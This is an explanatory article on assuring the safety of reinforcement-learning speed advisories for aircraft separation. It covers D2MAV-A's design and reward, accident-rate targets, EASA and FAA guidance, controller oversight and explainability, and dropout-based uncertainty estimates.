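# Safety assurance of reinforcement-learning speed advice for aircraft separation under model and state uncertainty

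## Aircraft separation and how a policy learns to give speed advice

Separation assurance means keeping aircraft at least a required distance apart. Air traffic controllers do this today, mostly by radio. The required distance, called the separation minimum, varies with the airspace; the main studies of learned speed advice for airliners use 3 nautical miles, about 5.6 km. Since 2019, researchers have trained neural networks to take over part of the task. Such a network uses data about the surrounding traffic to advise each aircraft to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The advice works well in simulation, but a network can still fail when the traffic differs from its training data or when the position data it receives are wrong. The safety problem is to find out how likely such failures are before anyone relies on the advice.

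A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, and a loss of separation is an actual one. In a near mid-air collision (NMAC), two aircraft come much closer than the separation minimum. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) sets the NMAC distance at 500 feet. Older papers often also call an actual breach a "conflict", so their results are easy to misread.

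### Who keeps aircraft apart

Several layers of protection keep aircraft from colliding, and they differ mainly in how far in advance they act. Before departure, traffic managers balance demand against capacity. Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, give ground delays as the standard example. If too many aircraft would reach a runway, merging point or route crossing at once, some wait on the ground.

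Once the aircraft are flying, tactical separation takes over. A controller watches one block of airspace, called a sector, works out which aircraft will come too close, and tells pilots to change speed, heading or altitude. People still make these decisions much as they did fifty years ago (Brittain and Wei, 2019, *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*). Brittain (2021), in *Learning-based decision making for safe and scalable autonomous separation assurance*, treats the controller's workload as the limit on how much traffic a sector can take, and proposes that each aircraft keep itself clear of the others instead of relying on a controller on the ground.

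If tactical separation fails, an onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS, or the newer ACAS X) tells the two crews to manoeuvre vertically, for instance one to climb and the other to descend. Speed advice belongs to the tactical layer and has to act minutes before the closest approach. Aziz and Wei keep the collision-avoidance system as the fallback for encounters that speed advice cannot resolve.

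Speed is a weak control, so there are many conflicts it cannot resolve in time. Suppose two airliners are flying at 450 knots on routes at right angles and are due over the same crossing point at the same moment. To pass 3 nautical miles apart, one must still be about 4.2 nautical miles short of the crossing when the other is over it. Slowing one aircraft by 20 knots opens 1 nautical mile every three minutes, so the manoeuvre takes nearly 13 minutes. If the conflict is detected only two minutes before the crossing, the same gap needs a speed difference of well over 100 knots. A cruising airliner cannot change speed that much, and it cannot stop and wait.

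Speed advice cannot separate two aircraft flying towards each other along one line, because changing speed only moves the place where they meet. In *AAM-Gym*, a test environment for air-taxi traffic, Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by assigning each simulated flight, before take-off, an altitude that no other flight between the same two landing sites was using. This leaves aircraft following one another along a route and aircraft crossing at a known intersection, which speed changes can handle.

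### Learning from reward

Much of the later work on speed advice starts from D2MAV-A, a policy that Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) trained by reinforcement learning in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. In D2MAV-A, the state is a description of the traffic, the action is one of the three speed advisories, and the policy is a neural network that gives each advisory a probability. After each action, a simulator moves the traffic forward and returns a reward, a number that the designers have defined to be high for good outcomes and low for bad ones. Training adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the average total reward per episode, where an episode is one complete simulation run.

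Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so later rewards count for slightly less. For D2MAV-A, γ is 0.99. With one decision every 12 seconds, a penalty almost 14 minutes away keeps half its weight, so a policy can in principle learn to slow an aircraft long before a crossing.

The hard part is working out which decision deserves the blame. An aircraft that loses separation may have had forty decisions behind it, most of them harmless. The value function V(s) helps here. It estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from state s if the aircraft keeps to its current policy. An action that turns out better than this estimate has a positive advantage, and one that turns out worse has a negative advantage. Looking a single step ahead, the advantage is

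A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward received and s′ the next state. D2MAV-A blends this with estimates that look two, three and more steps ahead.

Policy-gradient training then shifts the parameters so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. Large shifts can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the variant used for D2MAV-A, therefore limits what a single update can gain. Write ρ for the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

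min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds, with ε = 0.2. Suppose the policy gave "decelerate" a probability of 0.30 and decelerating turned out well. The objective improves as that probability rises to 0.36 and then goes flat, so the update has no reason to push further until fresh episodes come in. A small extra term favours policies that spread their probabilities, which keeps the learner trying alternatives early on.

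PPO raises the average reward over simulated episodes. It gives no guarantee about any single traffic situation, even one that occurred during training.

The episodes come from BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator developed at TU Delft, which runs faster than real time and limits each aircraft to the speeds its type can fly. Brittain and colleagues wrote an extension that runs 30 copies of BlueSky in parallel. On one workstation, it cut the time for 100,000 training episodes from 5–8 days to 3–5 hours.

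### Inside D2MAV-A

The policy's first input describes the ownship, the aircraft receiving the advice, with five numbers: its distance to the point where it leaves the sector, its speed, its acceleration, a label for its route, and the separation minimum. Seven numbers describe each intruder, a nearby aircraft the ownship must stay clear of: its distance to its sector exit, its speed, its acceleration, its route label, its distance from the ownship, and each aircraft's distance from the point where their routes cross. The input leaves out aircraft on routes that do not conflict with the ownship's, and aircraft on a crossing route that have already passed the intersection. Brittain and colleagues assume that all this information is available, for example from ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their position and speed.

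The number of intruders changes, but an ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed length. In 2019 Brittain and Wei therefore gave the network only the three closest aircraft. A later version took all the intruders as input, one at a time in order of distance. Both approaches require someone to decide in advance which intruders matter, and distance is a poor guide because the nearest aircraft may clear the intersection well before the ownship gets there, while one further away arrives at the same time as the ownship.

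D2MAV-A uses an attention network instead. The policy first converts each description into a vector of 128 numbers, s for the ownship and hᵢ for intruder i. A matrix W₁, learned in training, scores every intruder against the ownship, and the scores become weights:

scoreᵢ = sᵀW₁hᵢ

wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

c = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so c is a weighted average of the intruders and has the same length for two intruders as for twenty. Another learned step turns c into a summary of the traffic. The policy joins this summary to the ownship's vector and passes both through two layers of 256 units. It outputs the probabilities of decelerating, holding and accelerating, along with the estimate V(s). Averaging can lose information, however. Two intruders with identical descriptions produce the same c as one, and a dangerous intruder among many has a strong effect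 on c only if the policy has learned to give it a large weight.

Every aircraft repeats this calculation every 12 seconds, which is also how often radar updates positions in en route airspace. All aircraft carry the same network, trained on their pooled experience. In flight, each copy calculates advice from its own aircraft's view of the traffic, so two aircraft in one encounter can receive different advice. The aircraft do not negotiate, so any cooperation comes from having trained together and depends on the other aircraft flying the same policy. In the simulation, every aircraft was an Airbus A320, and none could leave its route.

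Brittain and colleagues trained and tested the policy on three sector layouts, with 30 aircraft per episode entering three to six minutes apart. They ran 200 new episodes per layout. In two of the layouts, every aircraft got through without a loss of separation. In the third, the average was 29.99 out of 30, and the reported spread is exactly what would result from a single pair losing separation once. With random advice, between 10 and 18 aircraft got through. The policy kept up its success rate with 100 aircraft per episode, but they entered at the same intervals, so the traffic lasted longer without being denser.

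### One encounter, scored

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, took D2MAV-A as the policy to protect with an add-on safety module, and kept the form of its reward. With d for the distance in nautical miles to the closest intruder, an aircraft receives at each decision:

- −1 if d is below 3
- −α + δd if d is at least 3 and below 10
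- 0 if d is 10 or more

Any advisory other than "hold" reduces the reward by a further ψ. If two aircraft lose separation, only those two receive the −1.

The 2021 paper states only that α and δ keep the reward between −1 and 0, without giving their values. The D2MAV-A paper lists α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ψ = 0.001. This δ cannot be right if the middle band is meant as a penalty, because the formula then gives +0.05 at 3 nautical miles and almost +0.4 just under 10, which would reward aircraft for flying near each other. Brittain and Wei used the same formula in 2019 with α = 0.1 and a slope of 0.005, which gives −0.085 at 3 nautical miles and −0.05 near 10. The δ of 0.05 is probably a misprint for 0.005.

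Two aircraft are flying at 450 knots on routes that cross at right angles, each covering 1.5 nautical miles between decisions. The ownship is 2 nautical miles farther from the crossing than the intruder. If both hold their speed, they will pass about 1.4 nautical miles apart. If the ownship had earlier flown 20 knots slower for nine minutes and then returned to 450, it would be 5 nautical miles farther from the crossing than the intruder, and the two would pass about 3.5 nautical miles apart. The table covers both cases with δ = 0.005, starting from the first decision at which the aircraft are less than 10 nautical miles apart. Its values are before discounting and exclude penalties for speed changes.

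| Decision | Distance, both hold | Reward | Distance, ownship slowed earlier | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | −0.053 | 9.8 | −0.051 |
| 2 | 7.2 | −0.064 | 7.9 | −0.060 |
| 3 | 5.1 | −0.074 | 6.1 | −0.070 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −0.084 | 4.5 | −0.077 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −1 | 3.6 | −0.082 |
| 6 | flight ends | | 3.8 | −0.081 |
| 7 | | | 5.0 | −0.075 |
| 8 | | | 6.7 | −0.067 |
| 9 | | | 8.5 | −0.057 |
| Total | | −1.28 | | −0.62 |

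The left-hand version stops at the fifth decision because the 2021 study removes an aircraft from the simulation once it loses separation. A "decelerate" advisory at all 45 decisions in those nine minutes would add only 0.045 to the total penalty. When the slowing has to begin, the future −1 still carries more than 60 per cent of its weight, so the reward favours early action. The reward also penalises a legal pass about half as much as the failure, which pushes the policy towards wider gaps than the rules require. With the printed δ of 0.05, the safe pass would have earned +1.90.

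### Model uncertainty, state uncertainty and unfamiliar traffic

Guo and colleagues distinguish two reasons to distrust an advisory. The first, model uncertainty, is uncertainty about the network's parameters, and more training data can reduce it. Suppose the training episodes contained thousands of crossings between two aircraft but only a few in which three aircraft reached an intersection within the same minute. Many different parameter settings would handle the common crossings equally well but give different advice in the rare one, and training would end at one of those settings more or less by chance.

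State uncertainty is error in the observed positions, speeds and headings, caused by sensors or communication. If an intruder flies at 450 knots and its report arrives 20 seconds late, the position the policy receives is off by 2.5 nautical miles, which is most of the separation minimum. More training on exact positions does not help, because even a network with the best possible parameters can give advice that suits the reported traffic but not the actual traffic.

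An out-of-sample scenario is a traffic situation or route layout unlike those in training. Guo and colleagues created such scenarios by training on the simplest of four sector layouts and testing on the other three, which have more routes and crossings. Model uncertainty tends to be largest in these scenarios because training data for them are sparsest. A bad observation can also turn a familiar crossing into an input unlike any in the network's training data.

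*AAM-Gym* shows that a policy can be much less effective in traffic it was not trained on. Brittain and colleagues applied D2MAV-A to air-taxi routes over New York and measured a risk ratio, the number of NMACs with the policy divided by the number without separation advice. In the training scenario, with 100 aircraft over 25 minutes, the best version reached 0.011, so it removed about 99 per cent of the NMACs. In a new scenario with 678 aircraft over five hours, the ratio was 0.49. Crowding probably does not explain the difference, because the new scenario had fewer flights per minute. Brittain and colleagues suggest training for longer or using a more complex training scenario.

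### Newer policies

Later designs have changed the set of manoeuvres, the training method and the description of the traffic. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2024) added climbing, descending and holding altitude to the three speed advisories, with a decision every 4 seconds. Its air taxis fly in lanes stacked from 400 to 1,600 feet, and the reward penalty for changing altitude is ten times that for changing speed, which encourages the policy to try speed first. It also replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, which can learn from experience gathered under older versions of the policy, whereas PPO needs episodes flown with the current version. This change allowed training on roughly ten times as much data. Murthy and colleagues kept D2MAV-A's attention design but replaced speed changes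 with a choice of five cruising altitudes. Their reward accounts for ground noise and energy use as well as separation. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) studies mixed fleets of small drones.

Aziz and Wei designed their policy to handle unfamiliar layouts. Its input has no route labels and describes each intruder by distance, bearing and relative velocity as seen from the ownship, so rotating the whole sector doesn't change the input. A transformer replaces the single attention step, which lets the policy compare intruders with one another as well as with the ownship. Each training episode had up to 20 aircraft on two randomly drawn routes that could cross at any angle. Aziz and Wei then tested the policy on three kinds of layout that it had not been trained on.

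The smallest version, with one transformer layer, did best overall. Averaged over all the test environments, including the one it was trained in, it had 0.002 NMACs per episode, against 0.027 for a policy built on attention alone. In two layouts with fixed merging or crossing routes, aircraft pairs spent an average of 30 and 97 time steps per episode in loss of separation. In the third, where each route bent at a random point, they spent 1,569, slightly more than the 1,486 under the attention-only policy, though the transformer still had fewer NMACs there. Aziz and Wei attribute the weak result to speed being the only control. Their aircraft could slow to a hover, which airliners cannot do.

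## What must be shown before learned advice can be trusted

Aziz and Wei's policy averaged 0.002 NMACs per episode over their test environments. That figure alone doesn't show whether the policy is safe enough to use, because it depends on how long an episode lasts and how busy the simulated sector is, and it counts aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other, not collisions. A regulator would ask for an accident rate per flight hour and a description of the traffic in which that rate holds. It would also want to know how the advice changes when the position data are wrong, when every aircraft in the sector runs the same network, and when the controller or pilot thinks the advice is wrong.

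### An accident rate to stay below

A target level of safety is the accident rate that a separation system must stay below. For en-route mid-air collisions, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, uses 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million flight hours. This limit applies separately to vertical, sideways and along-route loss of separation. By convention a mid-air collision counts as two accidents, one for each aircraft, so the limit in each dimension is one collision in 400 million flight hours.

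European states and their air traffic services use a broader target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, according to *Quantitative Safety Levels*. The target covers every kind of accident to which air traffic management directly contributes, including those on runways. ICAO's total for three dimensions is almost the same, but only by coincidence. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, prefers numbers to verbal categories because a word like "remote" can mean different frequencies to different organisations.

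The separation layers share the target. Write λ for the number of conflicts per flight hour that would end in a loss of separation if nobody acted, p₁ for the fraction that speed advice fails to resolve, p₂ for the fraction of those failures that the controller also misses, and p₃ for the chance that a loss of separation ends in a collision. The number of fatal accidents per flight hour is then

λ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

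Each aircraft counts its own conflicts, so a collision enters the rate twice, as the convention requires.

Some invented but plausible inputs show how rarely the policy may fail. Suppose each aircraft meets one such conflict every two hours, so λ is 0.5. For p₃, take two A320s at the same altitude whose closest distance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 nautical miles. An A320 is about 37 metres long and nearly as wide, or 0.02 nautical miles, so the two collide in roughly one loss of separation out of 150. To meet the target, p₁ × p₂ must stay below 1.5 in a million. If the controller catches 99 of every 100 failures, the policy can fail in at most about one conflict in 6,700. The limit is one in 67,000 if the controller catches 9 out of 10, and one in 670,000 with no controller. Measuring failure rates this low takes a very large number of simulated flights.

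Ground delays receive credit in the safety assessment because they lower λ, since fewer aircraft then reach a crossing together. Safety assessments of airliner separation conventionally give no credit for the onboard collision-avoidance system, so that it remains in reserve in case the assessment is wrong. Aziz and Wei's plan to keep this system as the fallback is sensible, but under this convention it would not relax the numerical safety requirement for the speed advice.

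Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. If one in ten of the policy's failures comes from a false position that also appears on the controller's screen, and the controller catches none of these, p₂ is 0.109 instead of 0.01. The policy can then be allowed to fail only once in about 73,000 conflicts. A safety case therefore has to list the data and equipment the layers share before credit is taken for more than one layer.

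### Where the rate has to hold

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain" (EASA, 2026). Its paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, written for a conference of aviation authorities, also suggests that authorities ask what the system should *not* be used for. For speed advice, the declared domain would have to limit traffic density, route types, aircraft types and sensor quality. Judging by its published tests, D2MAV-A's domain would be small: three sector layouts, only A320s, aircraft entering three to six minutes apart, no deviations from the route, and accurate positions for every aircraft.

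To show that the rate holds, developers have to test throughout the domain, especially at its edges. They also have to test factors in combination, because a policy might handle dense traffic and late position reports separately but fail when they coincide. Five factors with five settings each make 3,125 combinations, and each needs many flights.

Choosing which factors should define the domain is also hard. In *AAM-Gym*, D2MAV-A's risk ratio rose about 45-fold in a new scenario, even though that scenario had fewer flights per minute. A domain defined only by traffic density would have included the new scenario.

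In reinforcement learning, the policy's own decisions determine what traffic situations it is trained on. As it learns to keep aircraft far apart, training produces fewer close encounters and so less data about them. Because Guo and colleagues remove an aircraft once it loses separation, their policy is also never trained on what to do next. A developer would have to exclude that situation from the domain and say who takes over.

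The domain also includes position errors within the declared limits, so the accident target applies to them. Good performance under a typical error is little evidence that the policy meets the target across that whole range. A developer needs to plot the rate of losses of separation against the size of the error, up to the largest allowed, for each kind of error and for combinations. The tests must include persistent errors. Small random errors in each report partly cancel over the 45 decisions in a nine-minute manoeuvre, but an intruder whose reports are always 20 seconds late appears farther back than it is at every decision.

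Missing reports may be worse than inaccurate ones. D2MAV-A averages over the intruders in its input, so an intruder that stops transmitting drops out of the average. The policy's input is then the same as if that aircraft did not exist, and its advice does not indicate that data is missing. Tolerable behaviour might mean keeping the aircraft's last known position for a set time, or alerting the controller. The developer has to specify and test this behaviour, because training for average reward on complete data will not produce it.

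### One policy in every aircraft

When two aircraft would reach a crossing at the same moment, one of them has to give way. If both slow down by 20 knots, they arrive later but still together. Onboard collision-avoidance systems coordinate by exchanging messages, but aircraft that follow D2MAV-A do not. Their policy can learn a convention from the route labels, for example that aircraft on one route always yield to those on the other. Aziz and Wei removed the labels, but each aircraft still observes the other's bearing. At a right-angle crossing, one has its neighbour on the left and the other has it on the right, so training could still produce a convention based on bearing. Whether it has done so needs to be tested in encounters as close to symmetrical as the routes allow.

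A convention works only among aircraft that share it. Developers therefore need trials in which some aircraft ignore the advice, use an older version of the network or follow a human controller. For example, an airline that updates half its fleet on Monday and the rest on Thursday will have two versions in use for three days.

When aircraft share a network with fixed parameters, it tends to repeat an error wherever a similar encounter occurs, whereas two controllers seldom misjudge the same crossing in the same way. Airline schedules bring the same flights to the same crossing day after day, so one error can recur often. A failure rate averaged over random traffic can hide this repetition. The safety case should also include replays of the actual timetable and a list of the crossings with the highest failure rates.

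The number of speed changes matters because someone has to carry them out. With a decision every 12 seconds, 30 aircraft generate 150 advisories a minute. If a spoken instruction and its readback take 10 seconds, a radio channel can carry only six a minute, or one per aircraft every five minutes. The reward that Brittain and colleagues used does little to keep advisories within such a limit, because the penalty for each speed change is 0.001 and it takes a thousand changes to match the penalty for one loss of separation. When a person relays or follows the advice, developers should report three measures that an average reward combines: how many changes each flight receives, how often "decelerate" is soon followed by "accelerate", and how long before the closest approach the first useful advisory arrives.

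The developer must also specify when the system should stop advising, for example when an input lies outside the domain or when no speed change can create enough separation in time. The handover needs its own deadline, because changing speed no longer helps two minutes before a crossing and whoever takes over needs time to change the aircraft's heading or altitude. Tests should count both missed and unnecessary handovers, since a system that hands over too often leaves the hardest cases to a controller who was not expecting them.

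### Why code review does not reach the network

Regulators approve conventional aviation software largely based on how it was developed. Engineers break a requirement into smaller ones, write code for each, test it, and link every piece of code to the requirement it implements. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to find code with no purpose or a requirement that nobody implemented.

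A trained network breaks those links for two reasons, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting joint guidance on machine learning. People cannot directly understand the design of a complex model, and the detailed design that a machine produces does not trace back to what the function needs. In D2MAV-A, the matrix W₁ alone contains 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. No engineer chose any of them, and none corresponds to the requirement to keep aircraft 3 nautical miles apart. The program around the network, which multiplies matrices and takes exponentials, is ordinary code and could pass an ordinary review, but it would pass equally well with the parameters of a network that had learned nothing. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise traces the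 shortcomings of the existing standards to the change from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

EASA's proposed replacement is "learning assurance", which moves the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA wanted checks on whether the data sets are correct, complete and representative, and on the learning process and its verification. EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on operational data outside the training set. Its later research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, worked on methods for testing this ability to generalize, as well as data completeness and model robustness.

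These ideas suit supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers and an auditor can check them. A speed-advice policy is trained without such answers. Its data come from a simulator and its own earlier decisions, and the reward is the closest thing to a statement of what it should do. An auditor would therefore have to treat the reward as a requirement, and mistakes in a reward are easy to miss. The D2MAV-A paper gives δ as 0.05, which is probably a misprint. Code that used this value would reward aircraft for flying close together, yet it would still trace to its specification. The simulator needs an audit too, because a policy trained with aircraft that slow down faster than real ones will begin its manoeuvres too late.

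*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing procedure for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe, to reinforcement learning. It makes the procedure iterative, so that developers can revise earlier steps as they go. The worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything. A busy airspace sector would be a much harder test of the method, because the other aircraft there are learning too.

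### What the regulators have written so far

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 0 covers automated information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, the AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The same network could therefore be Level 1 if it displays "decelerate" on a controller's screen, Level 2 if the autopilot carries out that advice while the pilot watches, and Level 3 if it controls a drone that nobody is watching.

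EASA has only recently proposed guidance on reinforcement learning. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026 with comments due by 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. Even if finalized, Issue 03 would only be guidance.

EASA's proposed rules for trustworthy AI do not yet cover reinforcement learning. In November 2025, the agency published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers Levels 1 and 2 but only supervised and unsupervised learning, and a later extension will add reinforcement learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not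 published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields. EASA's terms of reference for the work include the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing, so the rules could cover learned separation advice. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, presented for the agency, also lists conflict detection and resolution among the expected uses of AI.

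The industry standard, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by its American counterpart, SAE International, is narrower. In the August 2025 draft, Issue 1 covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and the two bodies planned to add reinforcement learning in Issue 2. They hoped to publish Issue 1 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report (EUROCAE, 2026) still lists it as under development, and a EUROCAE working group page gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

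Issue 1 does not separate advice from automatic action, and it leaves human factors out of scope. Its scope depends instead on how severe a failure could be. Aviation assigns airborne systems a development assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. The draft goes no higher than level C and the corresponding levels for ground systems. Even if Issue 1 allowed reinforcement learning, it would probably exclude a network that controlled aircraft speed on its own, because a wrong command could lead to a collision.

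The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far published a plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (Version I, July 2024), but no detailed technical requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance says UAS could help shape*, the FAA acknowledged that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap separates "learned" systems, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. D2MAV-A would be a learned system, but the roadmap contains no assurance procedure specific to reinforcement learning. It scales the evidence to the risk and has no counterpart to EASA's levels. Applicants have to settle much of the detail case by case. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned to involve itself directly in projects that use AI and to ask applicants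 to disclose that use early.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Collision avoidance is one of its examples.

### A person who can understand the advice and refuse it

The earlier division of credit assumed that a controller catches 99 of every 100 failures. EASA is wary of such assumptions, warning that people may trust a system's output too much or too little and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Among its questions for authorities, it asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

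Speed advice is unusually hard to judge. At a right-angle crossing, the ownship may have to start slowing almost 13 minutes before the crossing, when both aircraft are still nearly 100 nautical miles from it and nothing on the screen looks wrong. A controller who refuses the advice may only find out ten minutes later that it was needed, when the remaining options are a turn or a change of altitude. The effects of accepting bad advice are just as delayed. Controllers therefore need to see what the system expects, such as which intruder the advice concerns and how far apart the two aircraft will pass with and without it.

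D2MAV-A's attention weights partly explain its advice, since a display could highlight the intruder with the largest weight, but this would not give the reason for slowing down. Guo's dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, goes further with SESAME, a method that trains a small "soft decision tree" to imitate the large network. Each branching point calculates a weighted sum of the input and turns it into a probability of taking each branch, and each endpoint holds a probability for each advisory. Because the tree is shallow, a display can show the route through it at every decision.

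If a tree that imitates the network agrees with it in 95 per cent of situations, then in the other 5 per cent the display explains a decision the network did not make. A small tree can represent mainly common patterns, so the disagreements are likely to be concentrated in unusual encounters, where the controller most needs the explanation. The developer should measure agreement separately in those encounters and warn the user whenever the two models give different advice.

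Guo reports that these explanations can help improve users' trust. Greater trust is useful when controllers are rejecting good advice, but if the explanation also makes bad advice more convincing, it raises p₂. A developer therefore has to measure how well people distinguish good advice from bad, which requires a simulator experiment in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong.

Such an experiment is difficult to make realistic. To show a catch rate of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, controllers would have to catch about 300 wrong advisories without missing one, for example 15 each for 20 controllers. In service, if the policy fails once per 6,700 conflicts and a controller handles 20 conflicts an hour, the controller would see a wrong advisory about once in 335 working hours, or roughly every two months. Someone who expects several errors in an afternoon will be more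 alert than someone who has seen none for two months. The experiment is therefore likely to overstate the catch rate, and the overstatement will grow as the policy improves.

Refusing good advice also creates risk. If one pilot declines to slow down, the other aircraft still follow a policy trained with aircraft that complied. The D2MAV-A experiments provide no evidence about either kind of error, because no controllers or pilots took part and the simulated aircraft followed all of the network's advice.

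A trial on live traffic could supply some of the evidence before anyone depends on the system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, describes an agent that learns in simulation and then runs on live traffic data with its policy fixed, without communicating directly with pilots. In such a trial, observers could compare each recommendation with what the controller did and record the reasons for disagreement. This would show much about whether controllers find the advice acceptable, but dangerous advice would be too rare to show whether they catch it.

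Claiming the controller as a safeguard lets a developer meet the target with a higher policy failure rate. It can also lower the severity of a wrong advisory, perhaps enough to place the system under level C, which has lighter development requirements. Both benefits depend on p₂, which has not been measured. Until someone measures it under realistic conditions, the cautious course is to design the policy as if the controller will accept its advice.

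## Uncertainty about the learned model, and dropout as a way to estimate it

If controllers tend to accept whatever advice appears, any warning that the advice may be wrong has to come from the system. D2MAV-A gives each advisory a probability, but PPO never compares that probability with a success rate, so a probability of 0.96 for "decelerate" doesn't mean that decelerating is right 96 times in 100. An even split between "decelerate" and "hold" may only mean that both would work.

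The output can also look most certain where the policy knows least. The last layer gives each advisory a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Outside the training data, the scores often keep growing in the same direction. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the leading advisory a probability of 0.79. Without any further training, doubling the scores raises that probability to 0.96, and tripling them raises it to 0.995.

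Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trace this false confidence to the use of a single set of parameters. In the earlier example of three aircraft reaching an intersection within the same minute, one parameter setting might score "decelerate" at 4 and the rest at 0, while an equally good one scores "hold" at 4 and the rest at 0. Each setting alone gives its top-scoring action a probability of 0.96. Averaging the two settings' probabilities gives "decelerate" and "hold" 0.49 each, which better reflects what the training data support.

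### Five passes and a draw

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on a few units working together. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units when the network is in use, runs the same input through the network several times and measures how much the output varies.

Guo and colleagues use dropout in one half of their safety module, DODA ("dropout and data augmentation"). The other half deals with errors in the observed traffic. They apply random masks to two hidden layers of D2MAV-A, presumably the two 256-unit layers after the attention step. If so, the drop probability of 0.2 turns off about 51 units in each layer on each pass. The masks would not change the attention weights, so variation between passes would not measure uncertainty about which intruder matters.

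Each of n passes produces an advisory aᵢ, and the module calculates the share of passes that chose each one:

P(a) = (number of passes with aᵢ = a) / n

The 2021 study uses n = 5. If three passes choose "decelerate" and two choose "hold", the shares are 0.6 for "decelerate", 0.4 for "hold" and 0 for "accelerate". The module then draws the final advisory at random, using these shares as probabilities. Twelve seconds later it runs five new passes and draws again.

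Drawing one of five advisories at random gives the same odds as following the advisory from a single pass, because all five come from the same random process. A majority vote would change the odds. If 60 per cent of all possible masks favour "decelerate", a single pass picks it 60 per cent of the time, and a vote among five picks it 68 per cent of the time.

The module therefore chooses advisories more randomly when the model is uncertain. A three-to-two split between two advisories does not make the aircraft slow earlier or keep a wider gap, and it does not alert anyone. Suppose two aircraft are due over a crossing at the same time, and both have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 for the same two advisories. They draw the same advisory 52 per cent of the time, which opens no gap. When they draw different ones, each is equally likely to be the one that slows, so the gains in separation partly cancel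 over several decisions.

The shares are also an ambiguous measure of model uncertainty, because Guo and colleagues do not specify whether each pass takes the most probable advisory or draws one from the softmax probabilities. If advisories are drawn, five passes that all give "decelerate" 0.6 and "hold" 0.4 will often split three to two, even though the dropout masks changed nothing. Keeping the full probabilities from every pass would distinguish this case from one in which three passes give nearly all the probability to "decelerate" and two give it to "hold".

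### The Bayesian argument and its condition

The case for reading the spread as model uncertainty comes from Bayesian statistics. Write W for the network's parameters and p(W | data) for the posterior, which gives the plausibility of each parameter setting after training. The ideal probability of an advisory in state s averages over all settings:

p(a | s, data) = ∫ p(a | s, W) p(W | data) dW

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of realistic size. Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(W). To sample from q, take a trained weight matrix M and set randomly chosen columns to zero, which is what a dropout mask does. With T such samples the integral becomes an average:

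p(a | s, data) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ softmax(f(s; Wₜ))ₐ

where f gives the scores. They show that ordinary training with dropout, plus a penalty on large weights, chooses M so that q comes close to the posterior of a related statistical model, a deep Gaussian process.

The argument therefore applies to networks trained with dropout, as Gal and Ghahramani state. Guo and colleagues describe the method the same way in their background section, but also claim that their module works with any pre-trained network without further training. These two statements are compatible only if the pre-trained network was trained with dropout.

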